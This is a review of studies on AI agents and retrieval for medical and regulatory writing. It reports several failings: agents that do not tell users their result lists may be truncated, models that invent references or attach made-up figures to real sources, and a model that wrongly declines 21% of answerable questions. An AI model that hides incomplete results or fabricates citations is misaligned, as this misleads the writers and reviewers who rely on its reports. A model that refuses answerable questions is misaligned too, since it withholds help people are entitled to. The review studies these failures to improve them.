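Suppose a medical writer asks an agent to draft the endpoints for a phase 3 trial of a new drug for ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease. Endpoints are the outcomes statisticians use to judge whether a treatment works.

| Step | What the agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance search | Looks for passages on endpoints in ulcerative colitis, limited to versions now in force | It finds a superseded draft, or general advice instead of the advice for this disease |
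| Registry query | Sets the condition, phase 3 and a start date, then opens each record to read its outcome measures | The phrase is too narrow, the agent reads only the first page, or it takes planned outcomes for reported results |
| Literature search | Searches PubMed for the trials' results and for studies of how well each measure works | It sees only abstracts, misses a retraction, or counts three papers on one trial as three trials |
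| Merging | Matches papers to registry records by trial number, compares them with the guidance and drafts the endpoints | It prefers the commonest endpoint to the recommended one, or attaches a reference to the wrong statement |

The loop is useful here because what the agent finds in one source affects what it should look for in the others. If the guidance defines remission by a particular score, the agent can look for trials that used that score and for papers on its reliability. If most of the trials used a different definition, the agent should return to the guidance and check whether the recommendation changed after those trials began.

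Merging findings from guidance, registries and literature is hard because the sources differ in authority. "The FDA recommends this endpoint", "eleven of fourteen comparable trials used it" and "one trial found a benefit on it" are separate claims, and each needs its own reference. Combining them into "this is the standard endpoint" makes a draft sound more authoritative but leaves the reviewer with fewer specific claims to check.

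Some systems add safeguards at particular steps. For the registry query, *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) uses several agents to label each trial "yes", "no" or "maybe". When they disagree, an inspector agent sends them follow-up questions. People decide any cases that remain open, including those where all the agents settle on "maybe". Other agents search the web for trials that a search of ClinicalTrials.gov alone would miss, such as those in the Japanese, Chinese and Korean registries, and people review these too. However, no one reviews a trial when all the agents answer "yes" or all answer "no", and agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

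*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes an MCP tool that writes bibliographic records straight to a file and gives the model only the file's location. Because the records never pass through the model, it can't change an author or a year, though it can still choose the wrong paper.

### Tool calls that fail without an error message

A tool can return an incomplete answer that looks complete. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such cases in 15 scientific databases, using ToolUniverse, the toolkit that contains the Harvard registry tools. They ran an agent on 198 test cases and confirmed 91 failures by hand. They chose databases with suspected problems and wrote the tests to expose them, so this is not a typical failure rate.

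Singh and colleagues traced 52 of the failures to the databases' APIs and 25 to the wrappers that connect the APIs to the agent. Only a few came from the agent misreading a good result, so switching to a better model would not fix most of the causes.

When a trial had posted no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the tool reported success and returned an empty list of outcomes, without the website's notice that no results had been posted. Zitnik Lab's documentation now describes a field that gives this information, which should fix the problem. In another test, Singh and colleagues asked for studies with "FDAAA 801 Violations", meaning breaches of a US law on trial registration and results. The agent searched for the whole phrase instead of "FDAAA 801" and found nothing. With the EU's trial registry, CTIS, the agent treated a partial set of results as complete because it misinterpreted how the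 registry splits them into pages.

The agent usually told the user about an obvious failure, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a list might be cut short. A reviewer is more likely to notice missing results if the system records each query, the total number of matches and the number of records the agent read.

### ClinAgent

*ClinAgent* (Vaccarella, Cantini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about trials in ordinary conversation. It has three tools. The first searches ClinicalTrials.gov. A model extracts fields such as the condition and treatment, and software checks their format before sending the query. The second tool searches PubMed, and the third runs Python code on the trial records the agent has saved. Code is well suited to counting and filtering because a model can easily miscount a long list. But the totals cover only the records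 fetched so far, so a count of 12 trials may leave out others in the registry.

The team tested the agent with Gemini 3.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They ran DeepSeek with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. All scores run from 0 to 1, and experts rated factuality and completeness.

| Measure | Gemini 3.0 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | DeepSeek V3.2 |
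|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a relevant response | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Plan quality | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Tool calls that worked first time | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Factuality | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Overall score | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The perfect score in the top row counts a relevant response as a success even if it is wrong. The next two rows show how the loop performs. Even with Gemini, only 56% of tool calls worked the first time. The plan-quality score is much higher because it gives credit when the agent corrects a failed call. It also deducts credit when the agent fetches information it already has.

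DeepSeek in thinking mode made the best plans but got by far the lowest marks for factuality. Its overall score doesn't make this clear because it averages the experts' ratings with the scores for responding and planning. For a protocol, factuality matters far more than an orderly series of searches, and even the best rating of 0.65 is too low to use the answers unchecked. Newer models may do better. The paper doesn't give the number of questions or experts, and it doesn't compare the agent with a system that searches only once, so it can't show how much the loop helped.

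### How errors pass from one agent to another

ClinAgent uses a single agent, but a deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report with references, often divides the work among several. Typically, searchers condense web search results, researchers turn these into notes, and an orchestrator coordinates them and assembles the final report. A sentence in the report may therefore be a paraphrase of a paraphrase. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to a game of telephone and examines where mistakes enter in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

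Their method tests each agent only against the material it received. An agent that faithfully repeats another's mistake passes, and the agent that introduced it fails. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, copies out the passages in an agent's input that support a given sentence and checks them in a fixed order. The sentence gets the first of these labels that applies:

- **Hallucination:** the input doesn't fully support the sentence.
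- **Uncited input reliance:** the input supports it, but some of the necessary passages had no reference.
- **Uncited output:** the passages had references, but the sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has references but lacks one it needs, for example when it gives a remission rate and a dropout rate but cites only the source for remission.

The team ran 20 research tasks on each system and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task. The table shows the share of sampled sentences with a mistake. The last row instead shows what share of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator.

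| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, one document at a time | 3.8% | 0.9% for summaries, 6.4% for excerpts | 14.9% |
| Searcher, several documents at once | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter, who drafts the chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final-report errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

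Agents that handled one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases. Combining several documents was much riskier.

In AI-Q, the orchestrator made fewer than half as many errors per sentence as the researcher, yet most errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator. One reason is that the orchestrator writes the final report, and many of the researcher's sentences never appear in it. The tracing method may also exaggerate the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that fails the test. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's reference, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

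The kind of mistake seems to depend on the model. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up about 31% of the mistakes by the orchestrator, which ran on GPT-5.2, and 79% of those by the researcher, which ran on the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B. TrajectoryKit used the small gpt-oss-20b throughout, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations, often a made-up statistic attached to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues didn't swap the models between roles, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

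Errors can become harder to spot as agents pass them on. In one case, a researcher agent invented a procedure and commands for scheduling Google's cloud software, and cited the official manual. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague statement that such scheduling was possible and kept the citation. The invented commands would have failed when run, but the vaguer statement looked reasonable. The same could happen in a protocol if an invented dosing rule became "dose adjustment according to the label".

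Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a reference that their references fully support. It rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first change and to 69.6% with the second, while report quality stayed about the same. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so chance could explain part of the gain. Still, both changes are easy to make, and passing on excerpts also gives a human reviewer the exact source text to check.

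The detailed diagnosis is based on only 20 tasks per system, none chosen to represent regulatory writing. On 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, the judge's labels exactly matched the human labels 76% of the time (kappa 0.62). The two people who labeled those sentences also disagreed on some of them (kappa 0.71), and a third person settled the disagreements. The tests also left out tables, which often contain the doses, visit schedules and results in trial documents.

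## How accurately do models answer questions about guidance when they are given it?

An agent that searches several databases can go wrong at many steps, so it is hard to tell how well the model uses the guidance it finds. A simpler test is to give the system a fixed set of guidance documents and ask questions that those documents answer. The FDA ran such a test on its own guidance, and its system answered fully and correctly about seven times in ten. Three medical studies each compared a model's answers to the same questions with and without the guideline.

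### The FDA's test of its own guidance

In *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (2025), Proestel, Jeng and colleagues at the FDA and IBM tested Golden Retriever, a RAG product made by IBM. They indexed 711 draft and final guidance documents that FDA clinical reviewers might use, leaving out subjects such as manufacturing and user fees. An analyst wrote questions and expected answers from 112 of the documents, chosen because they apply across many diseases. The tool searched using embeddings and listed up to three documents as references for each answer.

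The team first put ten questions to five models that were among the best available in September 2023. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all ten correctly, while IBM's Granite failed on five. The team chose GPT-4 Turbo for the main test of 112 questions because it gave more helpful detail. It did not answer all of those correctly, which shows that ten questions are far too few to approve a tool.

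Three clinicians scored each answer independently and then agreed on a final score. An answer failed if it contained any incorrect information or no relevant information.

| Question type | Questions | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong or irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26 | 88.5% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Open-ended or prompted | 51 | 72.5% | 21.6% | 5.9% |
| List | 26 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
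| Answer in a table | 9 | 33.3% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| All | 112 | 69.6% | 17.0% | 13.4% |

The paper also describes 86.6% of the answers as helpful and free of errors, but that figure includes partial answers. The 69.6% figure, which excludes them, is better for anyone writing a regulated document. Proestel and colleagues call the remaining 30.4% of answers "likely not acceptable".

The clinicians' independent scores agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance among more than two raters) of 0.552. One likely reason is that the scale separated correct answers from correct answers with helpful extra information, and whether extra information is helpful is a matter of taste. The table combines these two categories. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from 8% to 21%.

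### Where the failures came from

The tool cited the expected document for about 100 of the 112 questions (89.2%), but only 78 answers were fully correct. So for at least 22 questions, it cited the expected document but gave an incomplete or wrong answer.

Proestel and colleagues looked for the cause of each of the 15 failures. In four, the search returned the wrong document, and in another four, the wrong section of text. Three came from errors in reading tables in the PDFs. The other four came from the model itself. Three of those answers had poor or confusing wording, and one was a hallucination, which the team defined as a clearly false statement that the text didn't support.

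Eleven of the 15 failures began in the search, before the model wrote anything. A better model would have had little chance of answering correctly from the same wrong passages, although a current agent might notice that a passage didn't answer the question and search again. The count of one hallucination also depends on a narrow definition, and a user who receives a wrong deadline is just as misinformed when the error began in the search.

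The tool failed most often on questions whose answers were in tables, missing four out of nine. For one of these, the correct answer was a job title, "Chief, Project Management Staff", in a table in a draft guidance on managing drug reviews. The tool didn't give the title or cite the document. Nine questions are too few for a precise failure rate (the interval runs from 19% to 73%), but the result fits the known problems with extracting tables from PDFs.

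List questions caused more failures in total, seven of the 15. The tool's settings may be part of the reason. Because models in 2023 accepted only small inputs, the team had the tool include just two words on either side of each selected stretch of text. A list that ran past the end of that stretch would have lost its last items. A team building such a system today can give the model the whole section. Doing that, improving table extraction and adding a keyword search alongside the embeddings all look like better first steps than paying for a more expensive model.

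Some questions were also ambiguous. When asked about "safety reports", the tool gave an answer that was right for drugs already on the market but wrong for drugs still in trials. It neither pointed out the difference nor asked which was meant. Someone writing a trial protocol could easily have copied the wrong rule.

### A document finder or an answerer?

Proestel and colleagues concluded that the tool was better at finding the right document than at answering questions from it. They suggest using it as an improved document search, provided users check the source. They also suggest showing the relevant passage next to the answer to make mistakes easier to spot. The FDA began work on a tool of roughly this kind in September 2024. The Department of Health and Human Services' record of the project, *OPPQ Policy Bot (AKA Policy and Guidance Documents Search)*, describes a system that identifies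 guidance and policy documents and links to them for human review.

This is a sensible use, but the search needs checking too. The expected document came first for only 65.2% of questions and was missing from the list for about one in ten. A user who sees three plausible titles can't tell from them that the right document is missing.

The study's main weakness is that it had no arm without retrieval. FDA guidance is public, so GPT-4 Turbo had probably seen some of it in training and might have answered some questions from memory, especially the yes-or-no ones. The expected document was missing for about 12 questions, but the team attributed only four failures to a wrong document, so several answers were probably at least partly right without the expected one. The model may have remembered the information or found it in another guidance document.

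### Why compare a model with itself?

Many studies compare a product that uses retrieval with a different product that doesn't. If A and B are the two models, the difference in their scores has two parts:

A with retrieval − B without = (A with − A without) + (A without − B without)

When a model with retrieval is compared with a different model without it, the gap in accuracy reflects both the effect of retrieval and the difference between the models, which can be the larger of the two. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 4.48 on a five-point accuracy scale when given a German guideline on oral cancer, and the much smaller Mistral Small 3.2 scored 3.40 without it. GPT-5 scored 4.18 without the guideline, so retrieval accounts for 0.30 of the 1.08-point gap and the choice of model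 for 0.78.

Chatbots' answers also change over time. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* reports a test of free chatbots on guideline questions in 2025 and again in 2026. ChatGPT and DeepSeek improved, but experts found Perplexity's answers less useful the second time, even though they came with citations.

Two other studies tested at least one model with and without retrieval. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) used two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowed carotid arteries. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) used practice questions for the US cardiology board exam.

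| Study | Sources and questions | Models tested both ways | Change with retrieval | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | 1 guideline; 50 questions | 5, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | Accuracy up 0.64 points on a 1–5 scale; answers with a hallucination down from 42% to 4% | Model judge (Claude Sonnet 5), compared with 3 surgeons |
| Vach and colleagues | 2 guidelines; 85 questions | 1, GPT-4o-mini | Correct answers up from 20.0% to 57.6%; wrong answers down from 32.9% to 15.3% | 2 physicians, by consensus |
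| Tarabanis and colleagues | 109 guidelines and consensus papers, 14 textbooks; 449 multiple-choice questions | 14, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o | Accuracy up 1.2 to 32.6 percentage points; statistically significant for 9 models | Answer key |

### Which models gain most?

In the cardiology study, the weakest models gained most from retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from about 25% to 57.5%, while DeepSeek R1, the best model without retrieval, rose only from 86.9% to 88.1%. Part of Llama's gain came from retrieval correcting its tendency to choose answer "A" too often, which has little to do with cardiology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already fairly strong without retrieval, but still rose from 76.6% to 86.0%.

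Tarabanis and colleagues used a paired test, which compares the number of questions a model answered correctly only with retrieval to the number it answered correctly only without it. DeepSeek R1 answered only about five more questions correctly with retrieval, a difference that could easily be chance. The gains are harder to compare between models because each model rewrote the questions for the search in its own way and so may have received different passages.

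In the oral cancer study, the first set of questions seemed to show the same pattern. Mistral Small gained 0.94 points, while the gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.36) and GPT-5 (0.30) were not statistically significant. Models that start near the top of a scale also have little room to improve. Vollmer and colleagues then asked 25 more questions, taken from the guideline's recommendations, and on these DeepSeek gained 1.24 points and GPT-5 gained 0.64. How much a strong model needs the guideline apparently depends on whether it can answer correctly without it. People who write regulated documents often need the exact content of a particular recommendation, which even a strong model may not be able to reproduce from its training.

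Hallucinations fell more consistently, with a drop in all five models. GPT-5's rate fell from 28% to 4%. A hallucination here meant a claim that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or an invented detail. Answers with retrieval were shorter, averaging 264 words against 484 without it, which left less room for mistakes. But the drop remained after the team adjusted for length.

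The fall from 42% to 4% is good evidence that retrieval helped, but 42% is not a reliable estimate of how often these models mislead doctors. Surgeons in an earlier round of the study flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, while the model judge later flagged them in 36%. The reference answers also came from a 2021 guideline, so a model could lose marks for following different advice from elsewhere.

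### Can the graders be trusted?

The three surgeons who did the grading in the oral cancer study agreed closely on accuracy in the first round, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.959, where 1 means perfect agreement. This ICC is for the average of the three surgeons' scores, which is more reliable than any one surgeon's score.

But the surgeons may all have scored answers that used the guideline generously because they expected retrieval to help. Before the second round, Vollmer and colleagues used software to remove citations from the answers to hide which ones had used the guideline. When asked to guess, the surgeons were still right 98.5% of the time. The average score of one retrieval product, a custom version of GPT built on the guideline, rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second.

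Comparing a model with itself can't solve this, because the grader's expectations can still vary. The team therefore gave less weight to the surgeons' ratings and more to measures computed from the search logs, such as how often the right passage was among the first five results (92%). The model judge came from a different developer than the models it graded, and 95.7% of its scores were within one point of the surgeons', but a one-point margin is a loose standard when the average score is above 4 out of 5. The judge could also share the surgeons' bias, because the team validated it against their scores.

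Vach and colleagues hid the models' names from the two graders, who settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers don't report how often the graders disagreed, and one grader had helped write the questions. Grading bias alone is still unlikely to explain the results, because the share of correct answers nearly tripled.

The cardiology study avoids these problems by using an answer key, but its questions are multiple-choice, so a model can get one right by ruling out the three wrong options without knowing the answer. The format also differs from protocol writing, where questions don't come with a list of options.

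### The search is the weak point here too

Vach and colleagues traced the errors in their German neurovascular study much as the FDA did. Physicians marked 50 answers wrong across the four models tested with retrieval. One author attributed 40 of these to retrieval, eight to the model's reasoning and two to unclear questions. Some retrieval errors came from unreadable tables, and others from passages about the wrong procedure, such as inserting a stent when the question was about surgically clearing the artery. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no reasoning errors but still gave nine wrong answers, eight of them because of retrieval.

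The oral cancer study tested this more directly by skipping the search and giving DeepSeek-V3.2 the correct section of the guideline. The model's accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96 out of 5, and the judge found no hallucinations. The team tested only one model this way, but the result suggests that a capable model makes few mistakes on such questions once it has the right text.

### Do newer models and harder tests change the picture?

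Models now know more without being given any documents. In *Sino-US-DrugQA*, Fu, Chen and Lu (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions about US and Chinese drug regulation. The models answered 83% to 86% correctly from memory. Accuracy was four to nine points lower on questions that compared the two countries than on questions about one. Because models can answer so many questions from memory, a new study of retrieval that didn't also test them without documents would show even less about how much retrieval helps than the FDA's study did.

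Models with retrieval now get close to perfect scores on some multiple-choice tests. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) indexed 687 UK public health guidance documents and tested 11 open-weight models, the best of which answered about 99% of questions correctly. The models did less well when they had to write their own answers. The medium and large models usually covered the necessary points, but according to a model judge, even the best kept to the content of the relevant passage only 64% of the time and otherwise added claims or advice. Some of these additions may have been sound, because the judge was given only one passage and another could have supported them.

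Written answers about guidance were also hard to grade in this study. The two human reviewers had a kappa of only 0.46 with each other on whether an answer stated the guidance accurately, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.06 and 0.17, barely better than chance. Feldman and colleagues therefore don't rely on the judge's scores for accuracy, the property that matters most for a regulated document.

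*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of the difference between finding the right document and finding the right passage in it. The team, which includes FDA staff, built 17,223 questions from 700 FDA drug labels. They tested each model from memory, with the whole label, and with only the passage that contained the answer. The table shows accuracy on factual questions about a single section.

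| Model | From memory | Whole label | Exact passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 54.1% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.9% | 56.2% | 79.4% |

Giving GPT-5.2 only the right passage instead of the whole label improved its accuracy about as much as giving it the whole label instead of no label. Accuracy was lower for longer labels and for those with more tables. The average label is only about 7,700 tokens, which easily fits in these models' inputs, so lack of space can't explain the lower accuracy with whole labels.

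The grading may partly explain the low scores. The reference answers came from single passages, so a model that used the rest of the label to give a fuller answer could be marked wrong. In a small check of 19 factual answers, the model judge rejected four of the 12 that human annotators had accepted. The true scores are probably higher than those in the table.

Xiong and colleagues also included questions that the label couldn't answer. GPT-5.2 correctly declined almost all of these, but it also declined 21% of the factual questions that the label did answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly declined only 11%, but it answered 23% of the unanswerable questions. When someone is writing a regulated document, a wrongly declined question wastes time, but an answer the label doesn't support can put an invented rule into the text.

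### What remains untested

The FDA study and the three medical studies gave the system sources well suited to the questions. Retrieval can help much less when the sources are a poor match. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), for example, searching general medical textbooks or online health forums left average scores almost unchanged or slightly lower. None of the four studies included questions that the guidance doesn't address, although people who write protocols often ask such questions and need to be told that the guidance doesn't answer them.

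The German studies also made the search easier than it would be at a drug company, because with only one or two guidelines in the index, the system couldn't retrieve a similar rule from a guideline on another disease. The FDA study had a realistic collection but no control arm. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* (Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2026) compared GPT-4o with and without FDA guidance, but it was a pilot that checked drug labels and one trial protocol for compliance and didn't use a set of questions with graded answers. None of these studies therefore measured how much retrieval improves answers about regulatory guidance.

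None of the four studies measured whether users found answers faster or noticed the wrong ones. Those two things determine whether a tool with the error rate of the FDA's saves any work. The FDA's index contained both draft and final guidance, but the study didn't test whether the tool chose the version in force.

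## When does retrieval make answers worse?

A search across millions of documents, instead of one or two guidelines, returns many passages that don't help, and a model can do worse with those passages than with none. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, traced these losses from the search to the finished answer. The figures here come from the paper's revised version.

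The team used 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation service and half cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 responses. The basic retrieval system used embeddings to search PubMed, textbooks, Wikipedia and clinical guidelines once, then gave the model the top 16 passages. Nine medical students graded the passages and citations, and nine residents and clinical fellows graded the responses without knowing which had used retrieval. The 18 graders made 80,482 judgments.

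The relevance test used a list of "must-have" facts, nearly ten per question, that an adequate answer has to contain. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of these facts, even partly. This test is strict because accurate background information fails it unless it supports a listed fact. The lists are also imperfect. GPT-4o chose the must-have facts for the exam questions from experts' explanations, and a medical student who labeled a sample agreed with its choices 81% of the time (kappa 0.55).

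### From 16 passages to fewer than two

The table shows what happened to the passages for an average question.

| Step | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages retrieved | 16 | 16 |
| Relevant passages (21.8% of 16) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Relevant passages cited (48.5% and 27.4% of 3.5) | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| All retrieved passages cited (41.3% and 43.0% of them relevant) | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Irrelevant passages cited | 2.4 | 1.3 |

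Both models therefore cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. The search found an average of 3.5 relevant passages per question, but it found none for 31% of the questions, so the rest had about five each. It did worse on exam cases (15.5% of passages were relevant) than on patients' questions (28.1%). Exam cases describe symptoms and require a diagnosis, so the passage that contains the answer may look very little like the question.

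The loss of facts was similar. If a question needed ten facts, the 16 passages typically supported about four. The passages GPT-4o cited supported three, and those Llama cited supported two. In the FDA's test of its own guidance, most failures also began in the search.

The models also added references that didn't come from the retrieved passages. These made up about 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. The team checked a sample of them and couldn't confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

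### Wrong statements and missing facts

The graders found no factual errors in 136 of 200 GPT-4o responses (68.0%) without retrieval and 124 of 200 (62.0%) with it. The share of GPT-4o's responses that fully covered every must-have fact fell by 2.5 percentage points. Llama's results fell by 1.0 and 2.0 points on the same measures. One error is enough to fail a response, and the average response contained about 20 statements, so a small rise in the error rate can make many more responses fail. The share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were correct fell by only 1.6 points. The graders' agreement on factuality was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.51), so the six-point drop is a rough estimate.

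Kim and colleagues link the factual errors to irrelevant passages that the models cited. One GPT-4o response gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study of how the body processes the drug. The study had used a 400 mg dose but hadn't examined which dose was safest. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included them in its answer. Llama's statements were correct 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. The gap for GPT-4o was smaller, 97.1% against 95.2%.

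The models also left out facts they had included when answering from memory. The next table shows how fully the responses covered the must-have facts without and with retrieval.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

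Omissions are hard to notice, because a consent form that leaves out one risk can still read perfectly well.

These results are associations, and the first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it, so coverage would be higher in the first row than the second even if citing had no effect. The third row doesn't have this problem, because the search ran before the model wrote anything. But the facts the search missed may also be more obscure than the others.

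### A repair tested on nine models

Kim and colleagues then changed two steps of the system. The model first answered each question from memory, and the system searched with that answer instead of the question, much as QA-RAG searches with a draft. The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of the graded passages to filter out irrelevant ones. If no passage got through the filter, the model answered without any.

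They tested this version on 2,374 new multiple-choice medical questions. The table gives the accuracy of each model, from weakest to strongest.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
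| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The repair beat ordinary retrieval for every model. Its advantage over no retrieval generally shrank as the models got stronger, and the top two scored one point lower with the repair than with no retrieval. Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. On 1,278 diagnostic cases published in the JAMA medical journals, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and the repair recovered four of those five points.

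Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what is in textbooks and published cases, so retrieved passages add little and can still mislead them. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly.

The repaired system still made many mistakes. In a graded sample of 27 JAMA cases, 36% of the passages that Llama cited were irrelevant. Searching with the model's own answer can also misdirect retrieval. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks, but the model first favored parvovirus, so the search targeted parvovirus and missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis.

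All these tests used a single search per question. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes a system in which several agents search in rounds. Using DeepSeek-V3.1, the system scored 90% on a US medical exam benchmark, while the model scored 77.1% with one search and 77.5% with none. Some of this gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than the extra passages. Agents don't always help. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), adding agent search tools changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on current medical knowledge by between −3.2 and +5.6 points.

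### When the model can't know the answer

A regulated document needs traceable sources even if retrieval doesn't make it more accurate. Kim and colleagues accept this as a reason to use retrieval with strong models, but only if the system gets much better at choosing what to cite. Citing an irrelevant passage can make an unsupported statement look checked, and this happens in deployed products too.

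Much of what a sponsor writes about is also missing from any model's training data. Safety data on an unapproved drug and a company's own procedures are private, and a guideline may be too new to be included. Tests that use public exam questions don't measure how much retrieval helps with such material.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, came closer by testing facts that models are unlikely to have learned well. They wrote 639 questions from published reports of rare cases that standard guidelines don't cover, changing details such as the patient's age so that no question exactly matched its report. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and about 82% with retrieved reports, whereas GPT-5.4 lost accuracy with retrieval in the other study. GPT-5.2 also graded the answers, though physicians agreed with 93 of the 100 grades they checked. The collection always contained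 the report behind each question, which a sponsor can't count on. Still, as in the oral cancer study, retrieval seems to help strong models when the source contains something they don't know.

The models still made errors when Lee and colleagues gave them the correct report. The most common error among the leading general-purpose models was doing more than the question asked, such as adding treatment steps that went beyond the report. In a protocol, the same error could add a procedure that no source supports.

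*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* found little change on average but one large gain, on questions based on PubMed literature when the system searched PubMed. For Llama 3.1 70B, the overlap in wording with the reference answers rose from 21.9 to 29.0 out of 100. But on multiple-choice exams, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.3% when it searched patients' questions to online doctors.

Kim and colleagues advise teams to compare answers with and without retrieval again whenever the model, search method or collection changes. The answers without retrieval could also help catch omissions. If one contains a fact missing from the sourced draft, a writer can look for a source that supports it.

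### True passages that don't apply

A retrieved passage can make answers worse even if it is on topic and everything in it is true. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a test in which a language model answered factual questions with and without related documents that lacked the answer. The documents cut its scores by 30–40%. After the model was trained on examples with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%.

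*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares true passages that don't apply to the question with false ones. If a question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, the true passage might give the figure for 2016, while the false one gives the 2016 figure as if it were for 2015. Both point to the same wrong answer. The team tested each of six open-weight models on questions it had answered correctly from memory, and counted how often it switched to that wrong answer.

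| Passages in the input | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True but about another year, place or entity | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but inapplicable, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| Correct passage, then the false one | 3.9% |
| False passage, then the correct one | 38.1% |

A passage about the wrong year did little harm when the correct passage was also present. This makes a missed passage more dangerous than an extra one, at least when each passage states clearly what it covers. An outdated guideline could be similarly harmless if its chunk includes the date, because the chunk is then a true statement about the past. Without the date, it reads like a current rule and may mislead the model even when the new rule is also present.

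The six models had 8 to 32 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so stronger models may do better. One of them, OLMo 2 13B, also raised the average considerably. The true but inapplicable passage misled it 73% of the time, compared with an average of 21% for the other five.

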